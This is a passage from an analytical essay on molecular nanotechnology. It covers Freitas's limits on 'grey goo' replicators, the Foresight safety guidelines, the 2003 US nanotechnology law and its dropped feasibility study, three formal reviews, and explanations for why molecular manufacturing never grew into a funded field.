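Later in the book, Drexler described replicators loose in the environment, tough artificial "bacteria" that would eat anything, spread like pollen and turn the biosphere to dust within days. He thought a simple laboratory accident could start the process. Others had worried about such machines before him. Freitas and Merkle quote a 1972 lecture in which the physicist Freeman Dyson expected people to build self-reproducing machines in the following century. Drexler added an estimate of how quickly the danger could unfold and a name for it, "gray goo."

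### What would slow them down

Fourteen years later, according to Freitas (2000), nobody had published a systematic assessment of the danger. He set out to provide one in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*. The replicator he imagined has about 70 million atoms, including two of the arms from *Nanosystems* and a small computer, and copies itself in 100 seconds. He thought a replicator able to digest every kind of living matter could hardly be simpler. It eats the world's biomass, about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, of which 23 per cent is carbon.

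Freitas then looked at one limit at a time.

| Limit on the replicators | Assumption | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Copying speed | 100 seconds a copy, travel ignored | About 2 hours |
| Travel from one release point | Wind of 10 metres a second | About 30 days |
| Travel from a million release points | The same wind | 40 minutes |
| Waste heat | About 4°C of global warming | About 20 months |
| Sunlight, for replicators that eat rock | Solar collectors over all the world's land | 2.6 years to equal the mass of living things |

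As the two rows on travel show, an accidental leak from one laboratory would take about a month to cross the world on the wind, however fast the replicators multiplied. An attacker could avoid this delay by scattering them from aircraft.

Heat is harder to avoid. The Earth sheds heat as radiation, at a rate that rises with the fourth power of its temperature. In Freitas's model, a surface 4°C warmer sheds about 10¹⁶ watts more, roughly 500 times the power that humanity uses. If the replicators release heat faster than that, the planet gets hotter still, and eventually their food boils or burns. Freitas used Drexler's estimate that building a kilogram of product would release 100 megajoules, and multiplied it by the mass of all living things to get 5 × 10²³ joules. The last doubling, which accounts for most of the heat, would therefore take at least

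5 × 10²³ J ÷ 10¹⁶ W = 5 × 10⁷ seconds

or about 20 months. Faster replicators would run hotter and be easier to detect from satellites.

This figure is probably too high. Elsewhere in the paper, Freitas puts the chemical energy of the entire biosphere at about 10²³ joules, so his replicators would have to release five times as much energy as their food contains. If the last doubling releases half of that energy, it could finish in about two months at the same temperature. People would still notice in time to respond, but would have far less time to invent a defence.

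The result also depends on how much energy the replicators waste. Drexler thought that molecular machinery might in theory release only 0.1 megajoules per kilogram, a thousandth of the usual figure. At that efficiency, the last doubling could take as little as about 1,000 seconds without boiling the water in the replicators' food. Freitas answered that nobody had designed anything so efficient, and that plants and other organisms, after eons of evolution, still use about 38 megajoules to fix a kilogram of carbon. That is a good reason to expect the first replicators to be wasteful, but it doesn't show that physics rules out efficient ones.

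Freitas also showed where the doubling argument fails. If the replicators have to keep the Earth below 300 kelvin, they can double at regular intervals only until they weigh about 50 million tonnes, or 0.001 per cent of the biomass. After that, each doubling has to take twice as long as the one before, and consuming the rest of the biomass takes about seven months. But by his own growth formula, replicators that were already well spread out would reach 50 million tonnes in under two hours, and the seven months of warning would begin only then.

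Replicators might also run short of particular elements. Some published nanomachine designs contain up to 8 per cent sulphur, while the human body contains about 0.2 per cent. Freitas calculated that waiting for enough sulphur could make copying up to 41 times slower, though a designer could probably choose other elements.

His most worrying case was airborne dust that would build copies of itself from gases in the air and run on sunlight, so it would not need to consume anything alive. The replicators would need a graphite shield against ultraviolet light, which would make them larger and slow copying to about 2,750 seconds. They could still block out the sun in two days. If instruments first detected them when they covered 1 per cent of the sky, there would be about three and a half hours left.

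Freitas proposed catching the airborne replicators in nets. A million sites around the world would each launch 88 kilograms of non-replicating nanorobots, which would together carry a fine mesh covering the whole planet. One sweep of the atmosphere would take about 24 hours, much longer than the warning time. Freitas argued that the replicators would lack the light to keep multiplying exponentially once they had blocked the sun, so the defenders could catch up, and that better filters might clear the air in about 15 minutes. Both arguments assume that somebody has already built 88,000 tonnes of defensive nanorobots and put them in place. His conclusion that adequate defences are possible therefore depends on governments preparing before an attack, using technology as advanced as the attacker's.

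He therefore recommended satellites to watch for hot spots, a long research programme on defences, and an immediate international moratorium on building artificial replicators that could forage on their own. He exempted software simulations and living organisms from the moratorium.

In *Freitas on Gray Goo*, Finney (2000) thanked Freitas for bringing hard numbers to a debate that had relied too much on generalities, but did not think he had settled the matter. Another member of the mailing list replied to Finney with a better objection, arguing that before anyone could release replicators into the biosphere, countries would have used the technology to make fighter aircraft and large numbers of nuclear weapons. Freitas could therefore be right in every detail without having shown that there was a safe way to develop nanotechnology.

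### Do factories need replicators?

Freitas had already called it highly unlikely that such replicators would arise purely by accident, since designing them would take a long and deliberate effort. Phoenix and Drexler went further in their 2004 *Nanotechnology* paper, *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, and asked why anyone would make that effort.

They argued that rapid growth does not require a small machine that copies itself. A workshop can make all the tools for a second workshop even if no single tool can copy itself. A nanofactory would do the same, with each device performing one step under outside control. Jacobstein's *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (2006) compares a device removed from such a factory to a light bulb removed from its socket.

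A free-living replicator would have to carry its own instructions, find and digest its own food, supply its own power and survive outdoors. A manufacturer has no use for any of these abilities, and each makes the machine harder to design. So a mistake with a nanofactory would not produce grey goo. Drexler still accepted that physics allowed runaway replicators, but he now thought somebody would have to build them on purpose.

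This argument is convincing about accidents, and it is a large change from the 1986 scenario of a simple laboratory accident. It is less convincing about deliberate misuse. Drexler wrote that there was "no incentive" to do the difficult engineering, but people write computer viruses without any commercial incentive. Jacobstein conceded that determined terrorists might, with considerable difficulty, make replicators that could live in the wild.

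He also saw possible uses for replicators with strong safeguards, including medicine, monitoring the environment and fighting hostile replicators. Fighting hostile replicators poses a problem for Phoenix and Drexler, because it gives a responsible government a reason to develop much of what an attacker would need.

### Cheap weapons and sudden advantages

Phoenix and Drexler worried more about weapons than about runaway replicators. Weapons would be easier to build, and governments would pay for them. A nanofactory that could make a laptop could presumably also make a guided missile. Jacobstein expected high-performance aircraft and precision munitions to become cheap. He also noted that controls on nuclear weapons work partly because the raw materials are scarce, whereas a nanofactory would mostly need carbon.

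The doubling argument also applies to machines that people control. Suppose a nanofactory takes a day to make another, far longer than Drexler estimated. After ten days, a country with enough power and raw material would have about a thousand nanofactories for each one it started with. A rival that started ten days later would have about a thousandth as many.

Such a lead could make deterrence unstable. Nuclear deterrence works if each side believes that the other could still retaliate after an attack. A government that expects its rival to have overwhelming forces, or a defence against retaliation, within weeks may decide it is safer to strike first. The rival knows this and has the same reason to hurry. In a paper hosted by the Foresight Institute, the physicist Mark Gubrud argued that the balance of power would shift abruptly amid economic upheaval, and that the crisis would probably lead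 to rearmament and war before the technology had stabilised. He wanted arms control with inspections and, eventually, an integrated system of international security. He admitted that this would take unprecedented cooperation.

Gubrud's argument is harder to check than Freitas's because it depends on how governments would behave rather than on how fast the Earth sheds heat. It also assumes that the technology would arrive suddenly. If nanofactories improved slowly in many countries at once, nobody would gain a decisive lead in ten days. But it does not depend on anyone building a machine that consumes forests, and governments have started arms races before.

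### The Foresight guidelines

The best-known safety rules for the field nevertheless focused on replicators. Drexler and eleven others, including Merkle and Peterson, drafted them at a workshop in Monterey, California, in February 1999. They modeled the rules on the recombinant DNA guidelines that the US National Institutes of Health issued in the 1970s, which researchers continued to follow even where they were voluntary.

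The central rule was that artificial replicators "must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment". The drafters suggested several ways to achieve this:

- The replicator could depend on an artificial fuel or "vitamin" that does not exist in nature, so that it would starve if it escaped.
- It could receive its instructions by broadcast instead of carrying them, so that it would stop if the signal did.
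- It could have a date after which it would cease to work.
- If it did carry its own blueprint, the designer could encrypt it so that a single copying error would scramble the whole thing.

Encrypting a replicator's blueprint is meant to prevent it from evolving. Living things evolve because some copying errors leave an organism that still works, and occasionally one that works better. If every error ruins the encrypted blueprint, natural selection has no working variants to act on.

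These precautions are sensible for someone who wants to build a safe replicator, but they would not stop someone who wants to build a dangerous one. The drafters did not endorse any treaty that might. They argued that a 99.99 per cent effective ban would leave development to the 0.01 per cent who ignored it. They had a point, but the same people would also ignore voluntary guidelines.

The comparison with recombinant DNA was also weak. In the 1970s, biologists had experiments they wanted to do, and the main agency paying for them could insist on conditions. In 1999 nobody could build a replicator, so there was no experiment for the guidelines to change. Jacobstein rewrote the guidelines as self-assessment scorecards in 2004, and reported that talk of long-term risks and possible regulation had made it hard to get the guidelines accepted. By version 6, in 2006, he had added the argument for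 manufacturing without replicators and said the main risk was what people would make.

### How the idea became famous

The guidelines' drafters were still debating whether to publish them widely when Joy's *Wired* essay, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", appeared in April 2000. Joy feared nanotechnology, genetic engineering and robotics because their products might copy themselves and because small groups might need only knowledge, not rare materials, to cause mass destruction. He proposed giving up the most dangerous research.

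His essay introduced many watchdog groups to dangers that futurists had discussed for decades, as *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* (Hughes, 2007) explains. One of these groups, the ETC Group, later called for a moratorium on all nanotechnology research.

The essay also prompted more serious work on the danger. Freitas cited it in the first line of his study, and the Foresight Institute invited Joy to discuss the guidelines that May. He suggested requiring developers to carry insurance, so that insurers would give them a financial reason to be careful. But he and Freitas disagreed about defences. Freitas and Merkle argued that trying to stop the research would fail and mainly delay the responsible groups who might develop protection. Joy thought a worldwide shield of nanorobots would itself be too dangerous. His objection had some force, since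 Jacobstein later accepted that attackers might turn such a system against the people it was meant to protect, as in an autoimmune disease.

The University of Toronto Magazine describes the villains of Crichton's 2002 novel *Prey* as swarms of tiny, flying, evolving robots that infect people. *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy*, an article in a Harvard law journal, mentions the novel in a footnote alongside the anti-technology activists Jeremy Rifkin and Kirkpatrick Sale, and refers readers to a sceptical review by Freeman Dyson. Dyson had taken self-reproducing machines seriously thirty years earlier, but he objected that air resistance would make robots that small far too slow to chase anyone. Freitas had also assumed slow flight, giving his solar-powered nanorobots a speed of 0.1 metres a second, less than a tenth of walking pace.

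In April 2003 British newspapers reported that Prince Charles was worried about grey goo. The following year he wrote in the *Independent on Sunday* that he had never used the expression and did not believe that self-replicating robots would devour the planet. His article raised more ordinary risks, but the newspapers had linked him to the most dramatic danger they knew of.

Even the 2004 correction got a confused reception. The Institute of Physics announced it under the headline "Nanotechnology Pioneer Slays Grey Goo Myths", and the Foresight Institute's *Drexler Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004) described it in similar terms. Drexler complained that the *Sydney Morning Herald* had reported him as saying that there was nothing to fear from nanotechnology and, two sentences later, that weapons were a far more serious danger.

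### Good practice or damage control?

Drexler had good technical reasons to change his mind. He had described factories without free-roaming replicators in 1992, long before Joy or Crichton could have embarrassed him. In 2004 he still acknowledged that runaway replicators were possible, although denying it would have been the easiest way to calm people. He also shifted his warnings to another danger that he considered worse, which someone trying only to improve the technology's reputation would be unlikely to do.

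The timing makes this look more like damage control, since Drexler and Phoenix did not publish a paper devoted to the point until 2004. By then Smalley had accused Drexler of frightening children, the American programme had shut out his ideas, and the Royal Society was about to report. Drexler acknowledged part of this. He wrote that if he could start again, he would describe desktop factories sooner, so that people would picture a bulky machine with a fan and rubber feet, about as mobile as a printer.

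Drexler was less fair about where the fear had come from. In 2006 he blamed a misreading of *Engines of Creation*, and pointed out that he had explained there why sensibly designed replicators would need special materials and be harmless. But he had also written that the world could not risk certain kinds of accidents with replicating assemblers, and readers who remembered that warning had not misread him. He said in 2004 that he had sketched a worst case because he feared the public would be so taken with the benefits that it would ignore the risks. He was right to mention the risks, but wrong to leave the sketch uncorrected in public for so long after he had stopped believing that it described the likely danger.

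By 2004 it was probably too late to dislodge the story of runaway replicators. Anyone can follow the doubling argument in a minute, but following Freitas's answer requires understanding the Earth's heat balance, and following Phoenix and Drexler's requires some idea of how a nanofactory would work. Drexler blamed the catchy name, "grey goo", and thought that "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication" would have attracted less attention. The story was also useful to people who otherwise disagreed. It gave campaigners a reason to stop nanotechnology, novelists a monster, and the leaders of the official programme a reason to dismiss Drexler's whole proposal as fantasy. The prospect of an arms race between countries with cheap factories was less useful to all of them, and it sounded much like the arms races people already knew.

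## Why did governments fund nanotechnology but not molecular manufacturing?

Congress appropriated about $20.9 billion for nanotechnology research from 2001 to 2015, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2015), but no federal programme set out to build a nanofactory. Drexler's supporters blamed scientists and companies protecting their own money and reputations. Jones blamed the difficulty of the science, and Smalley thought the machines could never exist. Lobbyists did try to keep molecular manufacturing out of the main American law on nanotechnology, and they got what they asked for, but the field might not have grown even if they had failed.

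### How the word came to cover so much

By the late 1990s many scientists worked at the nanometre scale for reasons unrelated to assemblers. Physicists used scanning tunnelling microscopes to study single atoms, and chemists made carbon nanotubes. Electronics researchers knew that ordinary transistors would leak electrons if they shrank much further. In MIT Technology Review's *Will the Real Nanotech Please Stand Up?* (1999), the materials scientist Richard Siegel argued that people were already making materials with nanometre control. His example was a magnetic device, built from films as thin as a few atoms, that had greatly improved computer storage.

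*Engines of Creation* had made the word "nanotechnology" exciting, and some of these researchers wanted to keep the word but drop Drexler. Mark Reed, the head of electrical engineering at Yale, told the magazine that nobody had verified any of Drexler's ideas by experiment and that it was "time for the real nanotech to stand up". Don Eigler, an IBM physicist whose work involved moving single atoms, said that, judging from "what little I've seen", Drexler had had no influence on nanoscience.

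Sociologists call this boundary work, in which scientists mark some people and claims as outside legitimate science. *Bounding an Emerging Technology*, a 2011 study by Sarah Kaplan and Joanna Radin, treats the letters of 2003 as part of a contest over what counted as nanotechnology and who could speak for it. Boundary work can be fair or unfair. Reed had a good reason for it, since there were no experiments to point to in 1999, but Eigler's reason was weaker because he had hardly looked.

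The broad meaning of "nanotechnology" suited a government programme because ten federal agencies with different missions could all join the National Nanotechnology Initiative and each support the nanoscale research it already cared about. The table compares the programme's budgets with the income of the two main organisations devoted to molecular manufacturing, which Open Philanthropy took from their tax filings.

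| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| First budget request for the initiative (2001) | $464 million |
| Request for 2004 | $849 million |
| Authorised for five agencies, 2005–2008 | $3.7 billion |
| Federal budget for the initiative, 2015 | over $1.5 billion |
| Foresight Institute's revenue, 2013 | $814,135 |
| Institute for Molecular Manufacturing's revenue, 2013 | $2,194 |

The programme's budget for 2015 was about 1,800 times what the Foresight Institute had taken in two years earlier.

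### The study Congress nearly ordered

In February 2003 Representatives Sherwood Boehlert and Mike Honda introduced the *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* to give the existing initiative a basis in law. Their bill provided for outside reviews every three years, but neither it nor the Senate's bill included a study of molecular manufacturing. Yet the Senate sponsors defined nanotechnology in their bill as working "atom-by-atom, to create large structures with fundamentally new molecular organization", which sounds much like Drexler's own language.

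On 9 April Christine Peterson, the president of the Foresight Institute, spoke to the House Science Committee about pollution-free molecular manufacturing and cheap space travel. Three weeks later the committee met to amend the bill. According to its report to the U.S. Congress (2003), Representative David Wu proposed a feasibility study, and the members adopted it by a voice vote. Section 8(b) of the amended *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003*, headed "Study on molecular manufacturing", gave the National Academy of Sciences four tasks:

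1. Examine the current state of the technology that would make molecular manufacturing possible.
2. Determine the main scientific and technical barriers.
3. Review current and planned research that might help.
4. Develop, as far as possible, a consensus on whether molecular manufacturing is feasible. If it is, estimate when it might be possible on a commercial scale and recommend a research agenda.

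This was close to the independent review that Drexler wanted. The House passed the bill on 7 May by 405 votes to 19, according to the National Institutes of Health's summary, *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003*.

Congress dropped the study that autumn. In November the Senate passed a text that negotiators had already agreed on, and the House accepted it two days later, according to the NIH. President Bush signed it on 3 December. It authorised $3.7 billion over four years, as Government Executive reported in *Nanotechnology bill called 'historic'* (2003), but Congress still had to vote the actual money each year. In section 5(b) of the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003), Congress ordered a one-time study of the feasibility of "molecular self-assembly".

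Self-assembly is different because the molecules join by themselves, without a machine to put them in place. Chemists were already doing it in 2003, so nobody needed a study to find out whether it was possible.

A second change drew less attention. The negotiators dropped the "distribution of molecular manufacturing development" from the topics of a safety study the House had also requested, but kept self-replicating machines, their release into nature, and defences. Congress therefore still wanted advice on controlling such machines, although it no longer asked whether anybody could build them.

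The New Atlantis (2004), a journal whose commentary took Drexler's side, blamed the study's removal on the NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade association. The Alliance's president, Mark Modzelewski, mocked the idea that "some devious cabal" had removed it. But another Alliance official had already told a reporter that the group had asked Senator John McCain's staff to take it out. McCain chaired the committee responsible for the Senate's bill.

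That is good evidence of an attempt, but it doesn't prove that the attempt caused the change. The Senate's original bill had no feasibility study, so its negotiators may have resisted the House's version anyway. The new wording is also odd, because someone who simply wanted no study could have deleted the clause. Perhaps somebody wanted to satisfy the House with a harmless substitute, or the staff thought the two terms meant much the same.

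Supporters noticed at once that the study was missing. Nanotechnology Now's *Molecular Nanotechnology* (2003) urged readers to ask their representatives for it. Supporters did not get the study, and the clause on self-assembly is still in the U.S. Code.

The New Atlantis also argued that Washington was funding nanotechnology because politicians believed in Drexler's version of it. Some evidence supports this. On the day the House approved the Act, Representative Michael Burgess spoke of moving "from an age of miniaturization to an age of self-replication". But the House committee's written case for the bill rested on electronics, new materials and medicine, and its examples were sunscreens already on sale and cancer treatments at the laboratory stage. Drexler's vision may have helped win votes, but the agencies spent the money on other work.

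### Three reviews

Three formal reviews appeared over the next twelve years. Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering published the first in 2004. A National Research Council committee carried out the study that Congress had ordered and published it in *A Matter of Size* (2006). Open Philanthropy's review followed in 2015 and was the only one of the three mainly about molecular manufacturing.

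| Review | Remit | Space given to molecular manufacturing | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering (2004) | Nanotechnology in general, for the British government | Parts of two pages | The Drexler–Smalley letters, one paper by Phoenix and Drexler, the opinion of Whitesides | Dismissive |
| National Academy of Sciences (2006) | The US programme, including the feasibility of self-assembly | About three pages of an eleven-page chapter | A workshop of experts, published experiments, Drexler's theoretical work | Too early to predict |
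| Open Philanthropy (2015) | Whether the risks deserved further research by a grantmaker | The whole review | Five interviews, the two earlier reviews, some books | No consensus on feasibility, and no significant risk yet |

The British academies wrote that they had "seen no evidence of the possibility of such nanoscale machines" in peer-reviewed work, and no interest from mainstream scientists or industry. The claim about evidence is right if only experiments count, but too strong if calculations do too, because Merkle and his colleagues had published several calculations on tools for building diamond. The lack of interest was real, but it has no bearing on whether the machines are physically possible. The academies' statement would also have given young scientists who read it another reason to avoid the field, so it may have helped prolong that lack of interest.

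Open Philanthropy's review, which Nick Beckstead prepared and called a "shallow investigation", did not try to judge the technical arguments. Beckstead disclosed that he had worked with Drexler at Oxford. He talked to five people, including Drexler and Phoenix, and listened to three audiobooks. This was a reasonable way for a funder to decide whether to look further, but it added no evidence about whether the machines would work. Its most useful result was Jones's estimate that the field would grow significantly with about $150 million over ten years, an amount the American programme was spending every five or six weeks.

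### Why the American committee would not rely on the calculations

The National Research Council's committee quickly answered its official question. Self-assembly was plainly feasible for making materials and simple devices, because manufacturers already used it to make materials such as semi-permeable membranes and devices such as medical sensors. The committee then chose to consider a broader question that Congress had not asked, whether anyone could manufacture complex systems with molecular precision.

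It did so because self-assembly has a limit. When parts simply drift together, nothing corrects a mistake. If each joint goes wrong with probability p, the fraction of objects with n joints that come out perfect is

yield = (1 − p)ⁿ

If one joint in a thousand goes wrong, about 95 per cent of objects with 55 joints will be perfect, but only 37 per cent of those with a thousand joints, and about one in 22,000 of those with ten thousand. Making something complicated therefore requires a process that prevents or removes errors. Cells have such processes, and Drexler proposed to build machines that would have them too.

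The committee accepted that his arguments used established science, and it pointed to no specific mistake in them. It still concluded that such a system's range of possible reactions, error rate, speed, and energy efficiency "cannot be reliably predicted at this time."

These positions are consistent, because a calculation can be free of mistakes and still depend on a number that nobody has measured. The committee gave no worked example, but the earlier formula for side reactions provides one for the error rate. Drexler's minimal assembler needs an energy margin of about 18 kT between the right reaction and the wrong one. If a chemist calculated that margin but could be wrong by 5 kT either way, an ordinary uncertainty for such calculations at the time, the true error rate could be anything from one in 15 billion to one in 700,000. The machine works easily at the first rate, but at the second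 each copy of a 20-million-atom assembler contains about thirty faults.

A second reason was that someone can know a structure would be stable without knowing how to make it. The committee noted that the tools for building Drexler's parts did not exist and that his arguments did not yet amount to a research plan.

It compared Drexler's work to that of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, the Russian schoolteacher who published a theory of space rockets in 1903, and to current studies of space elevators. The comparison is fair to Drexler but doesn't particularly support him. Tsiolkovsky was right, and the Soviet Union launched a satellite 54 years later, but nobody has built a space elevator.

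"No flaw found" is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because the committee did not report checking the calculations in detail and could hardly have done so in about three pages. Jones, who had looked more closely at some of the book, thought its friction estimates were much too low.

The committee asked researchers to identify useful directions that biochemists were not already pursuing, to define the basic experimental steps that mattered most for the long-term goal, and to outline "proof-of-principle" studies that would be valuable in themselves. It named no specific experiments, although people sometimes describe it as having recommended some. It also said that funding should go to investigators who could produce experimental demonstrations and link them to the theory.

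This advice was sensible, but somebody who needs money to build the first tool cannot easily show that he can produce demonstrations with it. Still, the advice left room for funding. An American agency could have based a small programme on the six challenges Jones had just published, or on the list of specific reactions to try that the Nanofactory Collaboration would soon have. By 2015, Open Philanthropy could find no focused effort towards atomically precise manufacturing, only academic work with shorter-term goals.

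The change of wording in the Act therefore did less harm than supporters had feared. The committee surveyed relevant technology and discussed some barriers, which was much of what the House had wanted from the first two tasks. It would probably have reached no consensus on feasibility under any wording. But supporters did lose a committee with a duty to consider a research agenda and enough time to do it properly.

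### Did scientists keep the field small?

There is direct evidence of hostility, including the Alliance's lobbying, the remarks of Reed and Eigler, and the abusive emails Modzelewski sent to Glenn Reynolds, a law professor who supported Drexler. Modzelewski also called the ideas of Drexler's circle "comic relief". Smalley feared that frightening stories would damage the national programme. These people had a motive to exclude molecular manufacturing, and some acted on it.

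But fear for the national initiative's budget cannot explain why molecular manufacturing stayed a tiny field between 1986, when Drexler published *Engines of Creation*, and 2000, when the initiative began. Scorn may have held the field back from early on, since chemists were already laughing at Drexler's papers in 1990.

Jones rejected talk of a conspiracy. In the comments under *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*, he wrote that agencies were not funding molecular manufacturing research because very few scientists had applied to do it, and that few had applied because they did not think it had "the remotest chance of working". He was about to sit on a funding panel of the US National Science Foundation, and was one of three scientists advising Britain's main funder of physical science on a nanotechnology programme worth perhaps $80 million. These roles put him in a position to know,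 but they also made him one of the gatekeepers the supporters complained about.

Even if his account is true, the gatekeepers may still be at fault. If scientists expect referees to laugh at a proposal, they will not write it, and the agency's files will show a lack of applicants. Brian Wang, the supporter who argued with Jones in those comments, concluded from the exchange that it was pointless to seek money from a panel with Jones on it.

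The British case suggests that public funding was at least partly open to work on molecular manufacturing. Moriarty, an established experimenter with his own laboratory and a declared sceptic, asked for money to try specific reactions, and the research council funded him. Hardly any believers had laboratories, so there is little evidence of how an equally competent believer would have fared.

### Difficulty and impossibility

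Jones told Open Philanthropy that progress had been slow mainly because the science is so hard, though he agreed that ambitious and uncertain projects have trouble getting grants. He also disputed the supporters' claim that nobody had done relevant research. Agencies had not funded a programme in Drexler's name, but nanoscientists had spent years studying friction, surfaces and the movement of single atoms, and their results were directly relevant to *Nanosystems*.

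The later experiments support him. Moriarty had funding but still could not control the end of his microscope tip. CBN, the company in Ottawa, had to redesign the microscope before its reactions worked reliably, and it has joined at most 18 carbon atoms. More favorable treatment by the US government probably would not have produced a nanofactory by now.

But difficulty alone does not explain why so few people tried. Fusion power research grew large even though the problem was extremely hard. In *Micro Summaries on How Each Field Became Self-Sustaining*, Snodin and Kinniment give short histories of about a dozen technologies, though they note that the histories are speculative and written by non-experts. By their account, a false report of controlled fusion in the early 1950s convinced several governments that a race had begun, so those governments rapidly expanded their research. When fusion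 turned out to be very difficult, the governments declassified the work and a research field formed.

Fusion was different in two ways. Physicists agreed that it was possible, because fusion powers the sun, but they disagreed about how much the ribosome proved about stiff, dry machines. Governments also thought fusion might matter as much in war as the atomic bomb had. Drexler warned them of a similar race in molecular manufacturing, but few officials believed him. Governments will fund hard research for decades if they are convinced it can succeed, so the question is why they were not convinced about molecular manufacturing.

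Smalley's explanation is the simplest, since if nobody can build the machines, scientists were right to stay away. But his arguments were poor, and CBN has since done several things that they implied were impossible. Impossibility would also explain only the lack of a factory, not scientists' decisions. In 2005 nobody knew whether a factory was possible, so those decisions must have depended on what scientists believed. A stronger version is that chemists and physicists could sense, from long practice with surfaces and reactions, that the designs would fail in some way they could not yet specify. That sort of judgement is often right, but it is hard to distinguish from prejudice until somebody does the experiment.

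### The comparison with cryonics

Another possible explanation is that Drexler and his allies made enemies unnecessarily. In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017), Luke Muehlhauser compared molecular nanotechnology with cryonics, the practice of preserving people at very low temperatures in the hope that future doctors will revive them. He thought the two fields had failed to grow in similar ways. Cryonics companies had preserved only about 250 people since the 1960s. Muehlhauser was looking for lessons for Open Philanthropy, which wanted to help build up research on the risks of advanced AI.

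First, advocates of molecular manufacturing wrote for the public before they had done much technical work. Scientists in neighbouring fields resented the publicity, and some of them wrongly believed it had brought in a lot of money. Second, the advocates spoke dismissively of these scientists, whom they most needed to recruit. Third, and perhaps as a result, the scientists defined their field in a way that excluded the advocates.

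His evidence for the third point is much more detailed for cryonics. Cryobiologists, who study the effects of cold on living tissue, called cryonicists frauds and changed the rules of their professional society to refuse them as members. They threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels, so the cryonicists had to make their own. They also asked California's board of funeral directors to investigate the cryonicists and shut them down. All this comes from a history by a cryonicist, which Muehlhauser warned might be biased.

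The pattern fits Drexler fairly well. He published a scientific paper first, in 1981, but it was four pages long, and his popular book came out six years before *Nanosystems*. His allies at the Foresight Institute later described scientific evidence against molecular nanotechnology as an urban legend among chemists, which was unlikely to win chemists' support.

Muehlhauser was "very uncertain" whether any of this made much difference. He acknowledged that doubts about feasibility might fully explain why both fields grew slowly. He also spoke with early advocates of molecular nanotechnology but could not publish his notes, so readers cannot check how much he relied on their account.

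Doubts about feasibility are a serious problem for the comparison between cryonics and molecular nanotechnology. Both have bad relations with neighbouring fields, but both also make a central claim that most experts find implausible, so comparing them cannot show which factor mattered. A better test would be a field with solid science and arrogant advocates, or one with doubtful science and polite advocates.

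Publicity does not always do harm. Snodin and Kinniment date the establishment of research on clean meat, which is grown from animal cells, to a public event in 2013 where its developers unveiled a hamburger. Newspapers covered the event widely, and investors followed. But the developers had a hamburger to show, and before that they had a research paper and some government funding. When Drexler's machine drew publicity, he had only drawings and calculations to show.

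### Twenty years of DNA

The American chemist Ned Seeman took the opposite approach. He began working on structures made of DNA in the early 1980s, at about the time of Drexler's first paper. According to Snodin and Kinniment, he "plugged away for 20 years", largely alone. He worked out experimental techniques and ways of joining DNA into useful shapes, and made a series of impressive objects that had no practical use.

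By the early 2000s the tools for making and examining DNA structures were good enough to produce more exciting results, including molecules that walk along a track and, from 2006, DNA origami, and many new groups joined the field. Snodin and Kinniment choose 2001 as the year DNA nanotechnology became self-sustaining, partly because the National Nanotechnology Initiative had just started. They list atomically precise manufacturing as "Never Established".

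The public programme that did not fund molecular manufacturing was thus good for DNA nanotechnology, which Drexler himself came to regard as part of the best route to a nanofactory. Seeman could ask for money to make his next structure, and a referee could judge from the last one whether he was likely to succeed, whereas Drexler was asking funders to accept the final result of a long series of steps before anyone had completed the first.

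Seeman worked with DNA, whose strands pair up predictably in water, so a chemist with modest equipment could make something new. Drexler could not have run equivalent experiments on diamond in the 1980s, because the tools did not exist. He could have worked on protein design, the first step in his own 1981 plan. Other people did so with great success and won Nobel Prizes, but their work drew few people to molecular manufacturing. Patient laboratory work may therefore build a field without building support for a more ambitious idea attached to it.

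### What would settle it

Grant records would be the most direct evidence. They would show exclusion if referees had marked down competent proposals because of their connection with Drexler while approving similar ones that avoided his vocabulary. If there were almost no proposals, Jones would be right about what happened, though not necessarily about why. Agencies seldom release rejected applications, so somebody would probably have to ask scientists who considered such work in the 1990s what put them off.

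If American politics had been the main obstacle to molecular manufacturing, China or Japan should have moved ahead with it. Their governments had strong reasons to want cheap factories and superior weapons, and American chemists and lobbyists had little power over their laboratories. There is no sign that either country moved ahead. This is rough evidence against the idea that American interests shut the field out, and weaker evidence against the idea that it lost its reputation worldwide, since scientists everywhere read the same journals.

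Jones thought $2 million would pay for preliminary studies, many of which needed only computers, but years later he knew of no progress on the motor or the molecular valve. Neither difficulty nor impossibility explains why people left affordable calculations undone. Mainstream scientists were not interested enough to do them, and supporters either could not find the money or put their effort elsewhere. So the difficulty of the work probably explains why there is no nanofactory, while disbelief, some of it strengthened by the quarrel, explains why people spent so little on finding out whether one was possible.

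CBN may eventually provide better evidence, because it has money and does not depend on the goodwill of academic referees. If its list of reliable reactions grows quickly and it moves on to solid objects, neglect delayed the field by many years. Slow, expensive progress would support Jones. If molecular manufacturing is impossible, CBN and other teams would all get stuck at the same point, despite using different tools and materials.

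## Does concern about distant dangers draw attention from present ones?

While Drexler's supporters complained that scientists were ignoring molecular manufacturing, some philosophers thought it was getting too much attention. In their view, people who debated grey goo or universal abundance were neglecting more immediate problems, such as fine particles that might damage the lungs. Critics of AI risk now make the same complaint about talk of human extinction. But a distant danger could compete with a present one for public concern, research money or legislators' time, and evidence about one of these does not settle the others. Only the competition for public concern has been properly tested, and the results mostly contradict the critics.

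### How "if" turns into "then"

In *If and Then* (2007), the German philosopher Alfred Nordmann objected to a kind of argument that he found all over the ethics of nanotechnology. One of his examples came from the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which Phoenix had co-founded. It runs roughly like this:

1. If molecular manufacturing becomes achievable in the next 20 to 50 years, goods will become abundant everywhere.
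2. Our present economy would not suit an age of abundance.
3. We therefore need to prepare for a new one.

The "if" is missing by the third line of the argument. The conclusion follows only if the machines are likely enough and near enough to be worth preparing for, which was the point in dispute. Nordmann contrasted this reasoning with the response to global warming, where people first looked for evidence that the warming was real and then for ways to slow it, rather than starting with the ethics of living under water.

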